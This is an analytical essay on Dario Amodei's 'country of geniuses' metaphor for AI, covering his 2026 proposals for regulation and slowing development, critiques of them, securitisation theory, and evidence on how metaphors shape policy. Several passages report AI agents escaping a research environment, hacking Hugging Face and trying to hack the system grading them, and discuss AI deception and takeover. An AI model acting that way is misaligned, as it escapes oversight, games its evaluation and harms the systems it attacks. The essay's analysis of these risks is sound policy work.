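Amodei compares the AI of 2026 to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He would model the regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Companies could build what they like and sell it once the regulator certifies it. The regulator could ground a design if a fault appeared later, and everyone would accept that some accidents will happen and try to learn from them.

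The power to block a release works for aircraft partly because one crash can't destroy the country. An untested airliner is also fairly harmless in its hangar, whereas an AI model can do harm before it is released. Blocking release wouldn't have prevented the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the company Hugging Face.

Amodei allows that the most powerful systems may soon look more like weaponizable nuclear material, which threatens humanity and not "just" public safety. He says stricter measures might then be necessary but doesn't describe them, because he doesn't want to get ahead of the evidence. Governments don't allow plutonium to be sold to the public, regardless of any safety testing. They limit who can hold it, track small quantities, and send inspectors. Comparable rules for AI would probably require a licence to train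 or possess the most capable models, and ban publishing their weights.

Unlike an aircraft or plutonium, a country can behave differently when inspectors are watching and can plan to evade controls. States deal with other countries by spying on them, bargaining with them and deterring them, but Amodei proposes none of this for the geniuses themselves. His domestic rules treat AI as a product that a company makes, except for the tests for loss of control, which look for something like hostile intentions.

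In the June essay, he uses the country image mostly when discussing foreign policy. There he says that AI resets the strategic game "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". He makes this comparison when writing about China, but in the same essay he likens AI to an aircraft when writing about American companies.

Amodei could answer that the aircraft stands for today's models and the country of geniuses for those of a year or two later. That answer is consistent, but it brings back Hashim's objection. If Congress spent 34 months passing a testing law, the same time California spent on SB 53, it would finish in April 2029. By Amodei's estimate, the country would have existed for at least about a year by then, and the new law would be suited to the models that came before the country.

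### From testing to slowing down

By September, Amodei no longer thought testing was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement).

Amodei was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. Although the agents seem to have been trying to improve their grade more than to take over the world, they were the closest thing yet to the hostile country in his thought experiment.

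Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive and cheat, so researchers had something to study. He thought an extra year or two could then greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with governments helping where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

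*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that goes well beyond the June proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a leading model or use one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as public release, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

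Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. In ten months he had moved from proposing disclosure to proposing blocking powers and then speed limits. These proposals address much of Hashim's original complaint, but Congress had passed none of them.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

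Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November until January at the earliest, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The company would also try a 14-day version of the waiting period on itself.

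Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

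That is about 5 to 7% of the 42 days. The loss is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research. Its staff and AI systems can keep finding better methods during the delay, and the run that starts in January can use them.

The same group's estimates for waiting periods are much larger:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
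|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. The figures are modeled medians with very wide uncertainty, so the difference between two days and five is not reliable. The ranking still seems believable, because a waiting period interrupts the feedback from one model to the next every time, not just once as a postponed run does.

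Amodei's main stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks may be enough to fix many security holes. But he announced the delay under the heading "Pacing the Frontier", and it does very little to pace the frontier. If the estimate is roughly right, the sacrifice is also smaller than he suggests. Anthropic might lose some customers by releasing a model six weeks late, but it would hardly fall behind in the abilities that he thinks will decide the contest between states.

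Lifland's larger disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China is determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

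If the threat described in January is real, this fits it better than Amodei's plan does. A state facing the worst danger in a century would normally want to talk to the other governments threatened by it. Amodei does include China in his September plan, and he praised a hotline that the White House had set up with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, but he expects less from negotiation. The dispute therefore depends mostly on how long it takes to learn to build such a system safely and whether China would keep an agreement, neither of which has been established.

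### Who benefits from the warning?

A developer that calls its product a future world power is also advertising it. Customers like to buy from the leading company, officials listen to it, and frightened legislators may adopt the rules it suggests.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slower one. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. That is half of Amodei's January figure for the value of all human labour, $60 trillion a year. Amodei's essay warns that the geniuses could take people's jobs, but an investor would see those same jobs as the market. Karpf wanted regulation but doubted that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

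In August, David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's AI czar, made a different accusation against Amodei, that of "regulatory capture", according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* On this theory, Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which gets rid of start-ups and of models that anyone can download. Sacks said a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences, and would hold back American companies while China ignored the rules. He said Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while he himself thinks it is too powerful to centralize.

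Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the laws Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of computing, which affects downloadable models too because someone still has to run them.

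Exempting smaller firms is a good answer to the concern about start-ups. If testing cost $10 million a year, that would be about 0.015% of revenue for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, but 10% for a firm earning $100 million. An exemption spares the smaller firm that cost. It is a less complete answer about downloadable models, because the best of them could be powerful enough to need testing, and a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Sacks is right that strict rules would be harder on downloadable models, but that could be a sensible result of the risk as well as a benefit to Anthropic.

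Kahn sided with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

### What would tell the explanations apart

A sincere chief executive and a cynical one would both give these warnings, and Amodei could believe every word and still profit from them. The details of the rules he supports are more useful evidence of his motives. A company looking for easy rules would probably want one mild federal law that overrides state laws and protects companies that comply from lawsuits. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says instead that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability. This counts fairly strongly against Sacks's theory. However, Hashim says that Anthropic has watered down bills in the past, and Amodei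 admits to mixed feelings about SB 1047, the Californian safety bill of 2024.

Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, so he didn't invent them to sell Claude. Commercial interest could still influence which remedies he is willing to consider, and he has always ruled out the one that would stop Anthropic from building more capable models.

A costly sacrifice would be good evidence that Anthropic would choose safety over money, but it is unclear whether the November delay was one. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have had other reasons, since unconfirmed rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Still, a delay that shareholders seem to like doesn't show that the company would make such a sacrifice.

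Outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic gave anything up by delaying pretraining. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on an online forum, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers to safety was itself a sacrifice, and a third thought somebody would expose a fake pause. Records of how the chips were used between November and January would show whether the pause changed Anthropic's plans.

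Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about the safety of its models, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, treats this admission as proof that a long report can be incomplete. The embedded evaluators could provide much better evidence if Anthropic lets them publish what it would rather omit. They could compare executives' public statements with what they say to each other, and check whether safety staff ever win an argument that costs the company money.

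### How far politicians have adopted the framing

On the day Amodei announced the delay, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him calling this "a dangerous tipping point" and urging nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He had spoken two days earlier to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, so he was hearing the developers' warnings directly. He had also heard from Britain's AI Security Institute.

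Burnham gave a grave warning but responded with ordinary measures. He announced a cabinet committee and promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", under which developers would disclose risks and independent experts would check their work. He also ordered a review of every government department's defences after a cyberattack that he suspected AI had made possible hit the department that pays benefits. He treated AI as a security problem but didn't ask for emergency powers, and he wanted to protect human control rather than Britain's position against a rival state.

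Donald Trump, by contrast, said publicly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham raised the subject at the United Nations in September, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. His administration's record is more mixed, since Amodei credits a White House accord with recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators.

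Senator Bernie Sanders used much stronger language on 2 December, when he called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes him saying that leading experts warn AI could "wipe out all of humanity". He and Representative Greg Casar have written a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In securitisation theory's terms, he named an existential threat and asked for an exceptional measure.

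His audience in Congress hasn't accepted it. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) explains that only the president can formally declare an emergency, that no vote followed the speech, and that the bill had not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. The public may be more willing. In a Politico poll cited in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Voters also passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers in November, though people can oppose a data center because of their electricity bills.

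Sanders accepts a threat at least as large as the one Amodei described, but calls AI "a product" and thinks Congress should forbid the worst version of it. His remedy matches the scale of the warning more closely than Amodei's does. But, as Amodei keeps pointing out, an American ban doesn't bind China. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Gioino reports that Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill in January, the month Anthropic hopes to start training its next model.

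## What the word "country" assumes

Sanders calls AI a product and Amodei calls it a country, though both warn that it could be catastrophic. The word matters because people tend to choose policies that fit it. Someone who sees AI as a country will think of spies, treaties and armies. Matthijs Maas, who wrote the survey of 55 analogies for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that regulators who see AI as a product turn to product safety law, which does little about risks that arise while a model is still in development.

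Maas also lists what each comparison suggests to policymakers. An alien suggests deception, a strategic asset such as nuclear weapons suggests races between states, and a substitute for labour suggests retraining and compensation. A country of geniuses can suggest all of these, so Amodei and Anthropic have used it for very different purposes. Over time, they have also borrowed more from real countries.

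| Where the image appears | What it borrows from real countries |
|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | A large, skilled population |
| *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, 2025 | Military strength, in American or Chinese hands |
| Anthropic's Paris statement, 2025 | A new state's effect on world politics and wages |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026 | Intentions of its own, and a place on an adviser's list of threats |

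In 2024, "country" was mostly a vivid way of saying "a large number of people." By 2026, readers had to imagine a state that might have a will of its own. Statehood and a possible will came from the comparison, so they need separate support.

### A country or a collection?

Josh Brake, in *The Metaphor is the Message*, asks why Amodei didn't just write "a collection of geniuses". He says "country" implies governance, sovereignty and citizenship, and that no such thing exists here. (He also asks how anyone would measure a genius, which is close to Wolf's worry about yes-men.)

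The Montevideo Convention of 1933 says that a state under international law should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. The geniuses fit these criteria poorly. Their developer can delete them all when it releases a new model. Their data center stands on some other state's territory, a company decides what they do, and no foreign ministry could hold them to a treaty.

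The copies of a model don't act as a unit either. Two companies that are suing each other might both rent copies of the same model, which would then write the arguments for each side. Lawyers from one country do this every day, so it fits a country's population but not a state, which is supposed to have one foreign policy. Amodei's definition describes a population, but when he asks whether the country could conquer the world, he needs something more like a state.

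The best reply to Brake is that the copies might act together without a government. They share the same weights, so they may react to a situation in the same way without anyone giving orders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 sacrificed themselves for the group, which most governments cannot get their citizens to do. But those agents shared a task. Copies working for millions of different customers would have to find each other and agree on a plan while the customers and the developer were watching, and nobody has shown that they would.

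Brake is right that "collection" is the better starting assumption. For a hostile takeover, the word "country" is justified only if there is evidence that the copies would coordinate. Amodei's other worries mostly apply to a collection too. A collection of geniuses could still help a terrorist or take people's jobs, and a dictator who owned it could coordinate the geniuses.

### What would it want?

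Governments are hard to predict in detail, but they nearly always want to survive, keep their territory and have a working economy. Readers who hear about a new country will probably assume it wants these things too, but an AI might not want any of them.

Amodei's thought experiment allows for geniuses who are "strange and alien in their motivations", a possibility that many people who repeat the image leave out. This possibility makes the comparison with a country a lot less useful. Advisers know how to handle foreign states because they know roughly what states want. They can threaten a government that is afraid of losing something, or buy off one that is short of money, but threatening to switch off the geniuses achieves nothing if they don't care about being switched off.

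The comparison can therefore lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk. It makes hostility easy to imagine, because hostile countries are familiar, and it makes bargaining look easier than it may be.

The word "country" can also shift blame from the people directing the AI to the AI itself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when institutions describe AI in human terms, they may overstate its independence and obscure the human decisions behind it. If a company tells copies of its AI to cut corners and they do, blaming the "geniuses" leaves out the company's instruction.

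Readers on an AI safety forum argued about whether the geniuses would want power. One said an AI can understand that power would be useful and still not want it. A programming agent might recognise that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing some software, and still just write the software, because training shaped it to think about code. Another replied that power is useful regardless of how any particular mind works, and that even if one developer builds a system that ignores this, somebody else can build a stronger one that doesn't.

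The second reader may be right about what competition will eventually produce. But an adviser assessing one particular population needs to know how its developer trained it and how it behaves, and experience with France or North Korea won't help much with that.

### Nothing materializes

Amodei's country "materializes" somewhere in the world in about 2027. Hagens (2026), in *A Country of Geniuses*, thinks the image conveys the scale well (50 million geniuses would slightly outnumber the population of Spain), but complains that a country also has a "metabolism". A data center needs electricity, water, copper, silicon and cooling, and Hagens found almost nothing about these in Amodei's essay.

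By a rough calculation, the energy supply could be tight. Anthropic asked the White House for 50 gigawatts of new power for the whole AI industry by 2027. If 50 million geniuses shared all of it, each would get one kilowatt. A leading chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, so each chip would have to run about two geniuses at once. That may be possible, since one chip can already serve several users, but the population would still depend on somebody building the power stations.

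Hagens goes further and suggests that the abundance Amodei hopes for may be physically impossible. He mentions the price of silver and a coming shortage of copper, but he doesn't estimate how many geniuses the available materials could support. His evidence points to higher costs and delays, but it is far from showing that the abundance is impossible.

His argument is stronger when he asks who will deploy these systems, under what liability rules, and what will happen to the deployers if the systems fail. Unlike a country that simply materializes, a real population of AIs would have builders, owners, investors, suppliers and landlords, and a government could tax, license, inspect or sue any of them.

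In Amodei's defence, thought experiments are meant to leave things out, and he discusses the companies at length elsewhere in the essay, including his own. But this omission is the most serious, because the adviser's best options come before the country arrives. The adviser would know its address and the name of its chief executive, and would hear about it from building permits and electricity contracts years ahead, which is more notice than most threats to national security allow.

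### Fifty million and no more

The forum readers were also suspicious of the country's size. One compared the country with 50 trillion supergeniuses in the asteroid belt, thinking 10,000 times as fast as people. By simple multiplication, the supergeniuses would do a billion times as much thinking as Amodei's country, and humanity would hardly matter. The reader thought that 50 million geniuses made a good film plot because people could plausibly beat them, and asked why anyone should expect to face the problem at exactly that size.

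Others replied, reasonably, that the trillions would have to grow out of a smaller population, and that 50 million isn't arbitrary because planned data centers could run roughly that many. One reader pointed out that in the AI 2027 scenario, about 400,000 copies thinking at 79 times human speed are enough to settle who controls the future. That is equivalent to about 32 million people, probably far fewer than Amodei's country.

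A country-sized population is therefore a sensible place to start, but the word "country" makes it easy to forget how fast the population could change. Real countries grow by a percent or two a year, so an adviser can use last year's figures without much harm. For planning around AI, the growth rate probably matters more than the size, because it determines how soon an assessment goes out of date.

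### Whose adviser?

A national security adviser works for one government, and is the right person to ask if a rival controls the geniuses. But if nobody controls them, they threaten every country, and an adviser whose job is to protect one country may recommend something that makes the others less safe, such as speeding up work on a second population of geniuses.

O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, objected to this choice of judge before Amodei coined his phrase. Treating superintelligence as urgent pushes AI into forums like the National Security Council and the G7, which focus on great-power competition and the economic security of rich countries. Civil rights groups and poorer countries don't take part, so their concerns about jobs, discrimination and access get less attention.

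The public may also prefer AI to be regulated internationally. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries in which people compared possible sets of rules for AI. On average they favoured international over national regulation, and the preference was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing.

Security officials can read secret intelligence, they have money, and they can act within days, while an international agreement might take years. These advantages are good reasons to involve the adviser, especially in dealing with hacking and theft, but weaker reasons to put the adviser in charge. An economics ministry or a parliament would normally handle two of the five roles Amodei gives the country, the peaceful trader and the source of upheaval, and an adviser asked to rank threats will tend to see threats in them too.

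An adviser in Beijing could run the same thought experiment. The country of geniuses would then be in Virginia or Texas, and the report would be just as alarming.

### Is this securitisation?

Analysts use securitisation theory to study who is speaking, what that speaker says is in danger, whom they need to persuade, and which exceptional measures they want. Aschenbrenner's essays fit the theory much better than Amodei's.

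| | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Amodei, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A former OpenAI researcher | The head of Anthropic, through an imaginary official |
| In danger | The free world | Humanity in some passages, democracies in others |
| Audience | Mainly American officials and the technology industry | The public and policymakers |
| Measures | A wartime mobilisation | Transparency laws and chip controls |

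Amodei, as a chief executive, has no authority to declare a threat to national security, so he gives the line to an imaginary official who does.

The measures are the bigger problem, because the theory is about steps that ordinary politics wouldn't allow, and a law that makes companies publish their safety procedures is ordinary politics. Even his proposals of November 2026, which would let the government block the training of a model, would have to go through Congress like any other bill.

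One explanation is that he wanted the attention that comes with an emergency but not the emergency powers. If so, he roughly followed the advice of *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, which recommends managing AI's risks through conventional policymaking and not identifying AI as a threat. This explanation fits his domestic proposals, but his plan for a coalition against autocracies is much closer to what the theory describes.

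*Against Aschenbrenner* draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears's distinction between treating a threat as a matter of national security and treating it as a matter of humanity's security. Sears argued that governments failed to remove the existential threats of the 20th century because they kept putting national security first. The failure of the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control, seems a clear example. Amodei uses one image for both kinds of threat. The geniuses endanger humanity if nobody controls them and democracies if China does, so a reader can be frightened by the first danger and respond to the second.

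The national security framing could backfire on Amodei. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they treat decisions about regulation as yes-or-no questions about national survival, and almost any rule looks like surrender. Sacks used this reasoning against Amodei when he said that a regulator would hold American companies back while China ignored the rules.

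In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht objects to presenting AI's move into national security as a foregone conclusion. Aschenbrenner said the government project he described was mainly a prediction, but officials who believe a prediction can help make it come true. Telling an adviser to expect a "country of geniuses" in 2027 could have the same effect.

Whether the public seems to accept any of this depends on what the survey asks. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that the public appears to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February 2026 and found that they consistently chose rules over America's lead. Only the second survey asked people to choose between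 the two, and the results are compatible because people can want to win and still be unwilling to give up rules to do it.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that securitisation will succeed most easily where people can't check the warning against their own experience. This seems plausible for a country of geniuses, since nobody has experience of one. But it doesn't explain why Congress restricted so little in 2026, when the warnings were most dramatic. The theory may not be suited to that question. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, finds that they talk about AI's dangers in increasingly similar ways but govern AI differently. It argues that securitisation theory explains how AI got onto the security agenda but not much about what officials do with it afterwards.

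### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known rival picture in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change the world, but over decades. They reject the idea that it is a separate species or a new power.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations adopting those products. When factories first got electric motors, many owners put one where the steam engine had been and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will face similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are careful.

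They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that people dominate the planet because of their tools and institutions more than their brains, and that AI is one more tool that makes people more powerful. They expect many jobs to turn into supervising AI. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, a hostile country of geniuses would lack one of its main weapons.

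On this view, the company or government that runs the data center is the actor, and there is no new country to assess. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore resist policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. Such policies get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they leave a handful of companies in control, so a failure at one of them affects everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to strengthen what an attacker might target. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would put the defence in the recipient's email filter.

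O'Shaughnessy had made a similar case in 2023, calling AI's risks more evolutionary than revolutionary. He relied partly on doubts about whether more data and computing would keep producing better models, and those doubts look much weaker after the mathematical results of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends less on them, because a hospital can be slow to adopt even a brilliant system.

The AI Futures Project replied in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argued that people had taken up chatbots far faster than earlier inventions, often without waiting for their employers' approval. More importantly, a company can automate its own AI research without persuading anyone else to adopt AI. If this produced much better AI, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy wouldn't hold it back.

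Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified that "normal" didn't mean harmless or predictable. In November 2025, they and several of the AI 2027 forecasters published a joint list of points they agreed on. Both sides accepted that AI would be a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that AI that capable would not be normal if it arrived within a few years. They also agreed that researchers hadn't solved alignment, that companies should be more transparent, and that governments should watch for a secret burst of AI self-improvement. Much of their dispute was therefore about when such a system would arrive.

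The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with longer tasks, which fits the view of AI as a normal technology. The attack on Hugging Face fits less well. Slow adoption delays AI's benefits and some of its harms, but an attacker can use AI against a victim that hasn't adopted it. The comparison with electricity is also weakest where Amodei is most worried, because AI might try to escape human control and a dynamo can't.

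So the view of AI as a normal technology is a better guide to jobs, hospitals and most of the economy, at least for now. It is less useful to a government dealing with hacking, or with AI research that a company does in private.

### Do metaphors change anyone's mind?

Criticism of the word "country" assumes that the word has some influence. The classic evidence is the crime experiment that Maas cites. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical statistics in both versions. Of those who read about a beast, 74% suggested policing and punishment, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus.

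The gap was nearly as large (71% against 54%) when the researchers changed only one word and tested 253 adults online. Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most people pointed to the statistics. The gap disappeared when people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a version without the metaphor, so the word had to describe the crime to have an effect. In another experiment, the metaphor affected which information people wanted to look up, but only if it came at the start of the report, not the end.

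Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments and found no effect. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and in the first two experiments they also asked for participants' views beforehand. Three had only about 250 participants each, too few to detect a small effect reliably, but the fourth had 1,026.

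Reading about crime did move people toward enforcement, whichever word they saw. On a scale from 0 (two reform policies) to 2 (two enforcement policies), the average Dutch reader moved from 1.16 to 1.44 and the average American from 0.75 to 1.15. If AI works the same way, reading 20,000 words about danger may change people's views far more than the word "country" does.

The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied the following year in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They argued that the meaning of one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed. Americans rated it slightly closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform in 2014. When the researchers reclassified it and combined Steen's fourth experiment with a new one, 34% of the "beast" readers chose enforcement, against 30% of the "virus" readers. Under the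 old classification, the "virus" readers in the same data chose enforcement more often.

That result is fragile, particularly because the 2011 ratings came from only 35 people. Their other new experiment is better evidence because it dropped the ambiguous option. Among its 521 participants, 61% of those who read "beast" preferred more police patrols to school reform, compared with 53% of those who read "virus". The gap had shrunk from 18 percentage points to 8, while Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment differed by 22 points.

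In 91 experiments with nearly 35,000 participants, political metaphors had a small average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median opinion to about the 54th percentile. Changing a few words had almost no effect (0.04), while presenting a whole issue through a comparison, such as an election as a military campaign, had a larger one (0.22). Amodei's thought experiment is of the second kind, because he asks readers to reason about AI as a country for several paragraphs.

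Experiments on AI itself mostly compare hopeful and frightening descriptions. In a nationally representative survey, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*) found that people supported AI more after reading about it as social progress than as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves. In a study of 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, 2025) found that good news about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating AI.

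People often complain that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that Hoes and Gilardi tested this and found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. The stories could still affect what governments work on, though, because officials' time is more limited than people's capacity to worry.

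The metaphors people choose for AI seem to matter only a little to how much they trust it. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors from members of the public and found that these explained 3% of the variation in trust in AI beyond what age, other personal details and use of AI explained. Even that figure doesn't show that the metaphors affected trust, since people who already trust AI may be more likely to call it a friend.

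None of these experiments tested the image of a country of geniuses. Researchers could easily do so by giving some people Amodei's scenario and others the same facts about a company or a collection, then asking everyone what the government should do. Going by the evidence on crime, the groups' answers would probably differ slightly.

### When an analogy becomes law

Analogies may influence institutions more than they influence individual readers. A voter can forget a bad comparison by the next day, but a court that adopts one may have to follow it for decades, because judges often decide a new case by asking which old case it resembles.

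Maas gives several examples. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences for whether the weapons are legal. In lawsuits over image generators, artists have called the models collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. The other side compares a model to an inspector who measures every picture and keeps none, which would make the training much easier to defend under copyright law. If a chatbot resembles a search engine, American law may protect its developer from liability for what it writes, but the developer may have to pay if the chatbot is more like an author.

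The comparison can also determine who seems to own something. Maas describes how people who call data "oil" tend to treat it as belonging to whoever extracts it, while those who call it "labour" give a claim to the people who produced it. Amodei's geniuses raise the same question, since their developers trained them on other people's writing. Calling them a country may suggest that those writers are owed nothing, because countries don't usually owe royalties for what their citizens have read.

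A country would be an especially bad analogy for deciding liability. American courts generally can't hear lawsuits against foreign states, with exceptions such as commercial activity, but they can hear lawsuits against companies. Someone harmed by an AI system would be much better off if the judge thought of the system as a product rather than a country.
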